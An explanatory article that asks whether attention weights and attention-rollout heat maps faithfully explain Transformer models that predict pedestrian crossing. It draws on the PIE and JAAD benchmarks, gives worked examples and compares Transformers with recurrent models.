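# Attention as an explanation of Transformer models that predict pedestrian actions

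## What does a pedestrian action predictor do, and what is attention?

Pedestrian action prediction means estimating from a short video filmed from a car whether a pedestrian is about to cross the road. An automated vehicle needs this estimate early, because a car that reacts only once a person has stepped off the curb may not have room to stop. Many recent predictors are Transformers, neural networks that combine the parts of their input using attention weights, which are numbers that set how much each part contributes. Engineers can draw these weights over the video as a heat map, and some researchers argue that this makes Transformers easier to interpret than earlier networks. Judging that argument requires knowing what the weights do inside the model and what would count as an explanation of a prediction.

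### The task and its scores

For several years, research groups tested their predictors in such different ways that the results were hard to compare. *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2021) lists 14 models trained on the same public video. One model took a single frame as input and another took ten seconds of video. Some predicted the next frame, others an event up to three seconds away. About half drew samples from the whole time a pedestrian was in view, including frames in which the crossing had already begun, which inflates the score because recognising a crossing is much easier than predicting one.

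Kotseruba and colleagues defined the prediction task in their benchmark. A model receives 16 consecutive frames, about half a second of video at 30 frames per second, and outputs a probability that the pedestrian will cross. A threshold, usually 0.5, turns this probability into yes or no. The event to predict is the moment the pedestrian starts to cross or, for people who never do, the last frame in which they are visible. The observation ends 30 to 60 frames before that event, so the model has to predict 1 to 2 seconds ahead. This gap leaves time for an emergency manoeuvre, and the range stops at 2 seconds because people in city traffic are too unpredictable beyond that. On PIE, one of the benchmark's two datasets, the accuracy of the tested models fell by up to 20% as the gap grew from one second to two.

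*Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) and *TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) still use this protocol, with the same window and gap. In the *TrajFusionNet+* table of published results, the best accuracy on PIE rises from 0.86 in 2020, the table's first year, to 0.93 in 2023 and has stayed there since.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide, because most pedestrians near a road do not cross in front of the car. PIE contains 1,322 who do not and 512 who do, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about 72% of them without looking at a single frame. Researchers therefore also report two other scores:

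- F1 combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of actual crossers that the model catches), as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A program that always answers "no" catches nobody and gets an F1 of 0.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen crosser gets a higher probability from the model than a randomly chosen non-crosser. Guessing gives 0.5.

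Landry and Akhloufi's results provide a good example. They retrained a recurrent model from 2022 under harder conditions, and on one test set it reached a recall of 1.00 with a precision of 0.20, which means it predicted "yes" for almost everyone. Its AUC was 0.50, its F1 0.33 and its accuracy 0.20. Always predicting "no" on the same data would have been equally useless, but its accuracy would have been about 0.80.

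All of these scores are averages over samples, and each pedestrian supplies many of them, because the 16-frame window slides along the video and successive windows overlap by 60% or 80%. *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024) uses a stricter measure that counts a pedestrian as a success only if the model is right in every window. On the related task of judging whether a pedestrian wants to cross, this lowered one model's accuracy from 0.76 to 0.67 and another's from 0.70 to 0.55. A heat map drawn for one window may therefore correspond to a prediction that the model reverses a few frames later.

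Rasouli and Kotseruba also criticize the field's vocabulary, with reason. "Intention prediction" and "action prediction" are about equally common in the literature, and nearly all researchers use both terms to mean predicting the action. But people who want to cross don't always do so. In PIE, of the people who seemed to human observers to want to cross, 512 crossed in front of the car and 898 did not. A model trained on actions has to tell these groups apart, and the difference depends partly on the signals, the traffic and the speed of the approaching car, so a correct explanation of its prediction need not point to the pedestrian at all.

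### What goes into the model

Most predictors use several kinds of input at once. The simplest is the bounding box, a rectangle around the pedestrian defined by the coordinates of two opposite corners (four numbers). Over 16 frames, the box shows where the person is moving in the image and, from its size, roughly how near they are. Body pose is usually the positions of 18 joints (36 numbers per frame), which a separate program called OpenPose estimates. The image crop is a cut-out of the video, either tight around the person or 1.5 times as large to include some of the surroundings; some models use the entire frame. Vehicle speed is the speed of the car carrying the camera.

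Nearly all the training data come from two collections that overlapping teams at York University in Toronto recorded. Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2017), in *Are They Going to Cross?*, introduced JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving), and Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019), in *PIE*, followed it with the larger Pedestrian Intention Estimation dataset. ("Joint attention" here refers to people in traffic watching one another and has nothing to do with attention weights.)

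| | PIE | JAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Footage | over 6 hours, continuous | 346 short clips, mostly 5 to 15 seconds |
| Place | downtown Toronto | Europe (286 clips), North America (60) |
| Conditions | daytime, sunny or overcast | mostly daytime, from clear sky to heavy rain and snow |
| Annotated frames | 293,000 | 75,000 |
| Pedestrians with behaviour labels | 1,842 | 686 |
| Average time in view | 401 frames | 140 frames |
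| Vehicle speed | sensor reading for every frame | rough categories such as "moving slow" |
| Intention to cross | ratings by human observers | no comparable ratings |

The intention ratings in PIE come from more than 700 people who watched short clips and answered whether the pedestrian wanted to cross. JAAD has two versions for testing. The smaller one, JAAD-beh, contains the 686 pedestrians with behaviour labels, nearly all of whom are crossing or about to cross. JAAD-all adds 2,100 bystanders who are mostly far from the road. Kotseruba and colleagues found that including the bystanders raises a model's scores without improving its predictions for the pedestrians who are crossing or about to cross. The share of crossing samples that all of their leading models got wrong rose from 3% on JAAD-beh to 10% on JAAD-all.

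Takken and You (2026), in *NightSteps*, counted no night footage in PIE and only three night clips in JAAD, which JAAD's standard benchmark split leaves out. Models also appear to learn patterns specific to one dataset. Landry and Akhloufi trained several predictors on PIE and JAAD-all together, without vehicle speed because JAAD doesn't measure it, and then tested them on each dataset. Their own model's accuracy on PIE fell from 0.93 to 0.88, and an older model's accuracy on JAAD-all fell from 0.83 to 0.70. The missing speed data accounts for some of this, but they also suspect overfitting. An attention map from a model trained only on PIE may therefore reflect driving in Toronto as much as pedestrians in general.

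### How a recurrent model reads the frames

*Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) lists the main types of predictor as convolutional and recurrent networks, graph-based models, Transformers and, most recently, vision-language models. The relevant comparison for attention is between recurrent networks and Transformers.

A recurrent model processes the frames in order and carries a memory forward. At frame *t*, it combines the new input *x*ₜ with the previous memory to get a new one, *h*ₜ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁), using the same function *f* at every step. In the two common designs, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), *f* contains learned gates that control how much of the old memory is kept. After the sixteenth frame, a final layer turns *h*₁₆ into a probability of crossing. Information from the first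 frame can be lost during the 15 updates between *h*₁ and *h*₁₆.

Recurrent models can also use attention. PCPA (pedestrian crossing prediction with attention), which Kotseruba and colleagues proposed along with their benchmark, runs separate recurrent networks over the boxes, the poses and the vehicle speed, and a convolutional network over the image crops. Within each recurrent branch, it compares the last memory, *h*₁₆, with every memory in the sequence, turns the comparisons into 16 weights that sum to 1, and passes on the weighted sum of memories together with *h*₁₆. Another set of weights then determines how much each branch contributes. On PIE, the two attention mechanisms together raised accuracy from 0.83 to 0.87.

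The weight at position 10 applies to *h*₁₀, which already contains some information from frames 1 to 9. That weight could be large even if frame 3 determined the prediction, so those 16 weights don't necessarily measure the importance of the 16 frames.

### Attention in a Transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which was designed for machine translation and dropped recurrence. The network processes all the units of its input, called tokens, at the same time, and information from each token can reach every other token in a single step. *Is attention to bounding boxes all you need for pedestrian action prediction?* (Achaji, Moreau and colleagues, 2021) applied this design to pedestrian crossing in about the simplest way possible, using only the 16 bounding boxes as input.

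Their model first turns each box from 4 numbers into a vector of 128, using a learned linear map. Attention by itself ignores order (shuffle the frames and the same vectors come out, shuffled), so the model adds to each vector a fixed pattern of sines and cosines that marks its position in the sequence. It then computes three further vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another determine how much the first takes from the second, and the value is what it takes. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, the whole operation is

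$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where *d* is the length of a key vector. The product *QK*ᵀ contains one raw score for every pair of tokens, the dot product of a query and a key. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each scaled score and divides by the sum along the row, so that each row becomes a set of positive weights that sum to 1.

In an example with three frames and a key length of 16, the query of one frame has dot products of 8, 4 and 0 with the three keys. Dividing by √16 = 4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives attention weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. That frame's new vector is 0.665 times the first frame's value vector plus 0.245 times the second's plus 0.090 times the third's.

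Dividing by √*d* keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. Without it, the same dot products would give weights of 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003. The network would then learn slowly, because softmax hardly responds to small changes in the dot products when one weight is close to 1.

Two properties of the weights matter for reading a heat map. First, the weights depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 produce the same weights as 2, 1 and 0, so a weight of 0.665 means that a frame scored well relative to the other frames, but all of them could still be uninformative. Second, because the weights sum to 1, raising one frame's score lowers the other frames' weights. If the third frame's score rises from 0 to 2, the first frame's weight drops from 0.665 to 0.422, though the first frame has not changed.

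When queries, keys and values all come from one sequence, as here, the operation is called self-attention. In cross-attention, the queries come from one set of tokens and the keys and values from another. For example, tokens for the pedestrian's movement can use information from tokens for the image.

### From one set of weights to a prediction

A real model repeats this calculation many times. Each repetition within a layer is called a head and has its own learned way of making queries, keys and values. The model joins the outputs of the heads and mixes them with another linear map. The basic model of Achaji and colleagues has 8 heads in each of 4 layers. Each head has its own table of 16 × 16 weights, so one yes-or-no answer involves 32 tables and 8,192 attention weights. Showing "the attention" of this model as a single picture requires choosing one table, averaging several, or combining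 them by a rule such as attention rollout, which multiplies the tables of successive layers.

Information also passes through the model by routes other than attention. A residual connection around every attention step adds the token's old vector to the step's output, giving *x* + attention(*x*), which is then rescaled. This connection carries a frame's own content forward whatever its attention weights are. A small feed-forward network then transforms each token separately, again with a residual connection around it. The attention weights show none of these operations. Each layer also works on the output of the one below, so the token in position 5 of the third layer is already a blend of many frames, much like the memory *h*₁₀ in the recurrent model.

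The top of the stack outputs 16 vectors, which Achaji and colleagues average over time and pass through a final layer to get one probability. Many other Transformers, including the language model BERT and the Vision Transformer for images, instead add a classification token, which has no content of its own, to the start of the input. Only that token's final vector goes to the output layer. The choice affects what can be displayed, because a classification token has its own row in each table, with one weight for every part of the input. That row is the natural candidate for a map, and a model that averages has no equivalent row.

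The simplest box-only Transformer reached an accuracy of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.77 on PIE, and a version that also learned to predict the pedestrian's path reached 0.91 and 0.83. PCPA, with all of its inputs, had scored 0.87 and 0.77. Achaji and colleagues retrained PCPA on boxes alone and got an accuracy of 0.48, which they take as a sign that Transformers are superior. That conclusion seems too strong, because the retrained model's AUC was 0.42, worse than guessing, which looks more like a failed training run than the limit of what recurrent networks can do with boxes. They also report that their results changed markedly between runs with identical settings, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between architectures deserve little weight.

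### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation such as a heat map of attention weights is plausible if it convinces a person, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that these two qualities should be kept separate.

They imagine a text classifier with a heat map over the words. The map marks random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the first kind of map more convincing, so they trust correct predictions more often and do better at their work. The map helps them, even though the words it marks had no part in any of the predictions.

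A crossing predictor's heat map could also be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a model predicts "will cross" only because the car is slowing down, but its heat map highlights the pedestrian's head, which is turned toward the traffic. Most drivers would accept that map because people look before they cross, but it would mislead them about the model. A map that highlighted the speed reading would be faithful, though many viewers would find it odd.

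Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human approval cannot test faithfulness. If people could already tell how the model reached its answer, they would not need the explanation, so their judgement measures only plausibility. They add that claims that a method is "inherently interpretable" also need checking, and give attention as an example of a mechanism that people called interpretable before anyone had checked. But they think it unproductive to call a method unfaithful because of one counterexample, since every explanation simplifies and will be wrong for some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

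### Measuring what a prediction depends on

Testing a heat map for faithfulness requires a separate estimate of how much the prediction depended on each input. The estimate that takes the least computation is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input number changes very slightly. Grad-CAM uses gradients to make heat maps from image networks. It weights each of the network's internal feature maps by the average gradient of the output with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together and keeps only the positive values. The result is a coarse map of the regions that raised the output.

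Other methods change the input. Leave-one-out removes a single frame, word or sensor reading, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. If deleting the first of the three frames above lowered the probability of crossing from 0.80 to 0.79, that frame would count as unimportant by this measure, despite its attention weight of 0.665. Permutation shuffles one input, such as vehicle speed, across a whole test set, so that each pedestrian gets another's value, and measures how much accuracy falls. The result shows how much the model relies on speed in general, but it cannot explain any one prediction.

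A perturbation test checks how faithful an explanation is to the model. The tester masks the inputs in the order the explanation ranks them, starting with the most important, and tracks how fast the model's performance drops. If the ranking is faithful, performance should drop steeply, while masking the least important inputs first should do little damage at first.

These measures also have weaknesses. A video with a blanked-out frame is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the prediction may change because of the blank rather than the lost information. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume the parts of the input contribute independently. Sixteen frames from half a second of video hardly do so, because each is nearly a copy of its neighbours. Removing any one frame may barely change the prediction, and leave-one-out would then rate all 16 as unimportant, even if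 the model could not make its prediction without the frames as a group.

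## Why are Transformers said to be easier to interpret?

Achaji, Moreau and colleagues (2023) state the claim most clearly in *Analysis over vision-based models for pedestrian action anticipation*. They write that convolutional networks and Transformers both predict pedestrian actions well from images, but that "Transformers offer an advantage in interpretability due to their attention mechanism". They argue that engineers can display the attention weight on each input token, and that this gives insight into how the model reaches its decision.

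Anyone with access to the model can display its attention weights. Achaji and colleagues did not test whether these weights give insight into the model's decision; they drew maps for some predictions and judged them by eye. The advantage they describe is also an advantage over convolutional networks. Their experiments compare four models, none of them recurrent: I3D, which applies convolutions across space and time; ViViT, a Transformer for video; and two hybrids.

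### The comparison with recurrent models

An equally direct claim about recurrent networks is hard to find in the pedestrian literature. Researchers who replaced recurrent networks with Transformers mostly gave other reasons. Elgazwy, Elmoghazy and colleagues cite better generalization and speed in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction Using Vision Transformers*. In *CAPformer*, Lorenzo, Alonso and colleagues (2021) say that a Transformer trains in parallel and processes the sequence as a whole, which lowers the risk of losing early information.

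*Machine Learning-Based Pedestrian Intention Prediction Models for Collision Warning at Unsignalized Crosswalks* (Cangut and Alver, 2026) points out that self-attention lets a Transformer weight time steps differently, so in theory it could concentrate on a critical moment, such as when a pedestrian turns their head. But this is a claim about what the model can compute. The paper's own model could not have detected a head turn, because its only inputs were the position, velocity and acceleration of the centre of the bounding box. If one of its weights peaked at that moment, someone looking at the weights might still conclude that the model had detected the turn.

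Several recent papers don't treat Transformers as the transparent option. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) groups them with LSTMs and graph networks as data-driven models that critics call black boxes. In *Pedestrian Intention Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025) apply the same term to deep networks in general. In the review *Navigating Uncertainty*, Mirzabagheri, Ahmadi and colleagues (2025) describe older models built from explicit rules of pedestrian movement as having interpretable parameters, and contrast these models with deep learning as a whole. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) adds two uncertainty estimates to a Transformer, citing interpretability as the reason.

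The claim that Transformers are easier to interpret than recurrent networks is therefore mostly an inference. It combines the fact that attention weights can be displayed with an older argument about what LSTMs cannot do.

### What an LSTM can and cannot weight

Achaji and colleagues made that older argument in their paper on bounding boxes. They write that an LSTM has trouble relating frames that are far apart because of vanishing gradients, which means that the training signal shrinks as it passes back through successive updates. They add that an LSTM cannot weight its inputs by their relevance to the output, so it treats them all equally. In their account, adding attention to an LSTM removes this limit, but a model made only of attention can do better still. This argument is about performance and does not cover whether a person can follow what the model does.

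The point about equal treatment is also wrong if taken literally. An LSTM keeps its memory in cells, which it updates at each frame by the rule

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

where *g*ₜ is the new content, the input gate *i*ₜ and the forget gate *f*ₜ are learned functions with values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies cell by cell. Applying the rule repeatedly shows that the content added at frame *k* enters the final memory with a weight of *i*ₖ × *f*ₖ₊₁ × … × *f*₁₆. Suppose that in one cell every forget gate is 0.95, and that the input gate is 0.1 at frame 3 and 0.9 at frame 10. The content from frame 3 then has a final weight of 0.1 × 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.05, and the content from frame 10 has 0.9 × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.66.

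An LSTM learns to weight frames unequally, but it cannot weight frame 3 individually based on frame 16. The input gate at frame 3 depends only on the frames up to that point, and although later forget gates can respond to later frames, they scale everything stored in a cell together. A Transformer compares the two frames directly.

An LSTM also has no single weight for each frame. With 256 memory cells and 16 frames, it has 4,096 weights, one per cell per frame, and the content they apply to already depends on earlier frames. Few people would call those weights easy to interpret, but the box-only Transformer has twice as many attention weights (8,192).

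### Testing the argument for readable weights

Transformers are said to be easier to interpret because attention links any two frames directly and gives each link a number. The model already computes these numbers while making its prediction, so, the argument goes, an engineer can read off what mattered without a second method of explanation. *SignAttention* (2024), a study of a Transformer that translates sign language from sequences of body poses, states that a higher attention score means the model used more information from that frame.

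Attention's direct links connect single frames only in the lowest layer of a model that takes frames as its tokens. The scores in *SignAttention* belong to frames that an encoder has already processed, so a high score for one frame may reflect information from its neighbours. Achaji and colleagues tested two hybrids in 2023 that apply convolutions before attention. In I3D-Trans, convolutions merge the whole clip into one small feature map, so the attention layers have no separate frames to link. In Inception-Trans, a convolutional network turns each image into a single vector, so attention can weight whole frames but not regions within them. In both models, much of the processing an engineer would want to inspect happens in the convolutional layers.

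Attention weights also have the advantage of coming from the forward pass, the calculation that produces the prediction. They are exact quantities that the model used, whereas the result of a masking test depends partly on what the tester substitutes for the missing input. But the gates of an LSTM and the feature maps of a convolutional network come from the forward pass too. And knowing that the model used a weight isn't enough to work out how much the prediction would change without the frame that weight belongs to.

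The weakest part of the argument is the claim that attention needs no second method. Achaji and colleagues needed one, attention rollout, to get a map from ViViT's many tables of weights. Other researchers had devised this rule for the purpose, and a different rule could have produced a different map.

Heat maps are also available for other architectures. In the same paper, Achaji and colleagues acknowledge that methods already existed for visualising how convolutional networks work. *On the Road to Clarity* (2024) provides an example for an LSTM in a driver assistance model. The researchers computed a relevance score for each input feature, drew the scores as heat maps and compared them with maps of where people look. They measured agreement by normalized scanpath saliency, which is how far the heat map's values at the points people looked at are above the map's average, in standard deviations.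 The average was 0.53, where chance would give about 0. They also varied the content of the frames, for example by adding pedestrians, and found abnormal predictions that could matter for safety. Agreement with human gaze is evidence that a heat map is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the model. The same is true of an attention map that people find sensible.

The remaining advantage of attention weights is convenience, because they require no extra computation. The saving is small when engineers analyse a model offline. The box-only Transformer takes 1.63 milliseconds per prediction on a 2017 graphics card, so rerunning it with each of the 16 frames left out in turn adds about 26 milliseconds. For PCPA, which Landry and Akhloufi timed at 15.51 milliseconds on a different card, the same test would add about a quarter of a second. That delay would matter more in a moving car.

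### Attention weights in recurrent models

PCPA, the recurrent model with attention from the 2021 benchmark, is the most direct counterexample to the idea that readable weights are special to Transformers. Kotseruba and colleagues compute the weight on frame *i* from the last memory and the memory at that frame:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp(h_{16}^{T}Wh_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{16}\exp(h_{16}^{T}Wh_j)}$$

Apart from the division by √*d*, this is one row of a Transformer's attention table, with the last memory as the query. A single learned matrix *W* replaces the two that produce a Transformer's queries and keys.

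PCPA's weights are also much easier to display. The model has 52, with 16 for each of its three recurrent branches and 4 for weighing the branches against each other. Many Transformers have no equivalent of those last four. TrajFusionNet+, the 2026 model by Landry and Akhloufi, combines its image and trajectory branches in ordinary dense layers, so no attention weight shows how much each contributed. Its image branch uses "large kernel attention", which produces its weights by convolution, so there is no table of queries and keys to draw.

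Researchers also interpret PCPA's attention weights the way others interpret a Transformer's. *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (Li, Zhong and Müller, 2025) describes them as assessing the contribution of different moments and the relative importance of different inputs. That interpretation needs evidence for either architecture. On language tasks, attention weights over recurrent encoders agreed poorly with other measures of importance.

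Transformers still have one advantage over PCPA. In the first layer of the box-only Transformer, each attention weight applies to a token made from a single frame. In its higher layers, and in PCPA after the first frame, each weight applies to a representation that already mixes information from more than one frame.

The inputs may affect interpretability more than the architecture does. Li and colleagues argue that features learned from raw images are entangled, so it is hard to tell what each one means or contributes. Their Transformer instead takes named attributes from the annotations in PIE and JAAD, such as whether the pedestrian is looking at the car, making a hand gesture or standing near a crosswalk. A weight on an input called "gaze" is easier to understand than a weight on a patch of pixels, but an LSTM could take the same attributes.

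### Accuracy is a separate question

Papers on Transformers often present better scores alongside the benefits of attention, and the two are easy to confuse. The main comparisons with recurrent models are these:

| Source | Test | Recurrent model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achaji and colleagues | PIE, boxes only, accuracy | PCPA: 0.48 | encoder-only: 0.88; encoder-decoder: 0.91 |
| Lorenzo and colleagues | PIE, several inputs, F1 | PCPA: 0.770 | CAPformer: 0.779 |
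| Lorenzo and colleagues | PIE, boxes and image crops, F1 | PCPA: 0.723 | PCPA with a Transformer encoder: 0.750 |
| Cangut and Alver | PSI, F1 | bidirectional LSTM: 0.841 | 0.834 |
| Landry and Akhloufi | PIE, several inputs, accuracy | LSOP-Net: 0.89 | TrajFusionNet+: 0.93 |

The 0.48 is now mainly of historical interest. Lorenzo and colleagues retrained PCPA with image crops as well as boxes, but without poses or vehicle speed, and it reached an AUC of 0.82. This adds to the suspicion that the 0.48 came from a failed training run.

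CAPformer's lead of 0.009 is too small to mean much. When Lorenzo and colleagues trained PCPA themselves, its F1 was 0.735 with one random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) and 0.794 in a run without a fixed seed. One version of CAPformer reached 0.807 with a different seed from the one used for its published results. In their fairest comparison, they replaced PCPA's recurrent encoders with a Transformer encoder and kept the rest of the architecture, though they also changed the optimizer and tuned the settings. F1 rose by 0.027 on PIE and by 0.092 on JAAD-all, but by only 0.002 on JAAD-beh.

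Cangut and Alver instead found that an LSTM did slightly better than a Transformer. They trained their models on PIE and JAAD, then fine-tuned and tested them on PSI, a dataset with more complicated social situations. The best of their three models, an LSTM that also received information about nearby pedestrians, had an F1 of 0.846. They suspect that their Transformer needed more data.

Transformers currently have the highest scores on PIE. LSOP-Net, a recurrent model from 2025 with attention over time, is 0.04 behind TrajFusionNet+ in accuracy. But TrajFusionNet+ also predicts the pedestrian's path and builds a graph of the scene, so the gap reflects more than the choice between recurrence and attention. The gap also depends on the training data. When Landry and Akhloufi trained models on PIE and JAAD-all together, two recurrent models, PCPA and the older SF-GRU, each had an F1 of 0.69 on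 PIE, the same as the original TrajFusionNet. On JAAD-all they did clearly worse, at 0.50 and 0.47 against TrajFusionNet's 0.66.

These scores do not measure how easy a model is to interpret. They only compare its predictions with what the pedestrians did. Replacing every attention map with random noise after the predictions were made would not change any F1 score. Accuracy still matters when choosing a model, because an interpretable model that predicts badly is of little use in a car.

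Achaji and colleagues showed 26 volunteers half-second clips of a pedestrian's bounding box, drawn as a black rectangle moving on a white background with everything else removed, and asked whether the pedestrian would cross. After a training phase, the volunteers were right on 70% of the 44 test clips on average. The best volunteer was right on 88%, close to the Transformer's accuracy on PIE. The researchers took this as a sign that bounding boxes alone contain enough information to predict crossing, but added that it does not directly imply that people and Transformers use the same patterns.

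## What do attention maps of pedestrian predictors show?

Achaji and colleagues (2023) used attention rollout to draw attention maps for ViViT, a video Transformer. When the input showed only the pedestrian, the maps for correct predictions highlighted the person's head and legs. When the input also included the surroundings, ViViT often predicted correctly while the maps highlighted the road, the sky, buildings or parts of the car carrying the camera. How much these maps reveal about the model depends on what rollout calculates and on whether anyone has tested the highlighted regions.

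### How attention rollout works

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, designed rollout to deal with the mixing of tokens between layers. They trained a six-layer language model to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should agree with "key". But in the examples they plotted, the classification token's attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer, where each token was already a blend of several words.

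Rollout traces the weights back to the input in three steps:

1. Average the attention matrices of all heads in a layer, which leaves one matrix per layer.
2. Mix each matrix half and half with the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This allows for the residual connection. Adding the identity makes each row sum to 2, and halving brings the sum back to 1.
3. Multiply the mixed matrices together, with each later layer on the left.

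Take a model with two tokens and two layers, and suppose that averaging the heads gives

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Mixing each of these with the identity gives

$$\hat A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

and the rollout is their product:

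$$R=\hat A_2\hat A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.76&0.24\\0.27&0.73\end{pmatrix}$$

The 0.76 is the share of the first token's final vector that rollout traces to the first input, summed over two routes. In the second layer, the first token takes 0.8 from itself, and 0.9 of that came from the first input, which gives 0.72. It takes the other 0.2 from the second token, and 0.2 of that came from the first input, which gives 0.04.

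The allowance for the residual connection has a large effect on the result. Without it, the product of the two original matrices is

$$A_2A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.64&0.36\\0.48&0.52\end{pmatrix}$$

and the second token's share from the first input rises from 0.27 to 0.48. The model and its predictions are the same in both cases.

For an image, one more step turns the rollout matrix into a heat map. *Data-efficient image transformer for landscape character classification and visual comfort prediction*, a study of hospital grounds, describes this step for a model with 12 layers and 6 heads. The researchers took the classification token's row of the matrix, arranged its 196 patch values in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarged the grid to the image's 224 by 224 pixels. Each patch covers 16 by 16 pixels, so any smooth shading finer than that comes from the enlargement. If a model shrank a 600 by 600 pixel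 crop of street video to the same grid, each cell would cover about 43 by 43 pixels of the original. A pedestrian 100 pixels tall would span little more than two cells, so the map could barely separate the head from the legs.

### What rollout assumes

Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout makes "many simplifying assumptions". The main one is that each layer blends the tokens in proportion to the attention weights, which leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how information would spread through attention, not of how the model's internal vectors change.

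Averaging the heads treats them as equally important. If one head gives two patches weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, rollout averages these to 0.5 for each patch, even if the second head has no effect on the model's prediction. Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads for simplicity, but they also describe a way to analyse them separately.

The equal split between attention and the residual connection is also a convention. In a real model, a token's old vector might be much larger or much smaller than what attention adds to it. Because the split is applied at every layer, the minimum share of a token's final weight that stays on the token itself falls from a quarter after two layers to 1/4,096 after twelve.

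Rollout also leaves out the final layer, which turns the model's output vector into a probability. Reversing the sign of that layer would change every "will cross" to "will not cross" without changing the maps. Because rollout values are never negative, a patch that lowered the probability of crossing can look the same as one that raised it. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) presents an alternative that combines attention with gradients and relevance scores, removes negative contributions and produces a separate map for each possible answer.

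Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout with two other measures of importance. One was blank-out, a form of leave-one-out that replaces each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and records the change in the probability of the correct answer. The other was the gradient. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the words in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. These are the averages for the verb task over 2,000 sentences:

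| | Blank-out | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Raw attention, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Rollout through all six layers | 0.71 | 0.54 |

Rollout did much better than raw attention from the last layer, but hardly better than raw attention from the first layer, which needs no tracing. The agreement also depended on the task. For a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, rollout's correlation with gradients was only 0.13, and raw attention's was 0.09.

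A second method from the same paper, attention flow, treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each input to the output. On the verb task, its agreement with gradients (0.61) was higher than rollout's, and its agreement with blank-out (0.70) was about the same as rollout's. But the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling the number of image patches multiplies the computation by 16, which makes the method poorly suited to video.

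Researchers first used rollout on language and then extended it to vision, according to the survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023). The correlations from the verb task may not hold for a model that predicts pedestrian actions. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* adds that the original evaluation included no benchmark independent of the network under study, and that raw attention was the only earlier method it compared with rollout.

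### Four video models and two crops

Achaji and colleagues trained their four models on PIE using nothing but images. Each sample covered the usual half second of video, from which the models received every second frame, 8 in all. The researchers prepared the images in two ways. The tight crop followed the pedestrian's bounding box, enlarged by 5% of its height, with padding to fill the fixed input size. The wide crop was a square of 600 by 600 pixels centred on the pedestrian, which took in part of the street. On PIE's standard test split, the results were:

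| Model | Accuracy, tight | Accuracy, wide | AUC, tight | AUC, wide | F1, tight | F1, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D (convolutional) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| I3D-Trans (hybrid) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Inception-Trans (hybrid) | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| ViViT (Transformer) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

On AUC and F1, every model did better with the tight crop and I3D always came first. Achaji and colleagues make this claim in general, but it isn't true of accuracy. Inception-Trans was more accurate with the wide crop, while ViViT was equally accurate with both and beat I3D on the wide one. When the researchers split PIE at random instead, the ranking changed from one split to the next, though I3D and ViViT generally did best. Those two models had already been trained on Kinetics, a large collection of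 human action videos, while the attention layers of the two hybrids were trained from scratch, so the comparison can't show whether attention itself helps.

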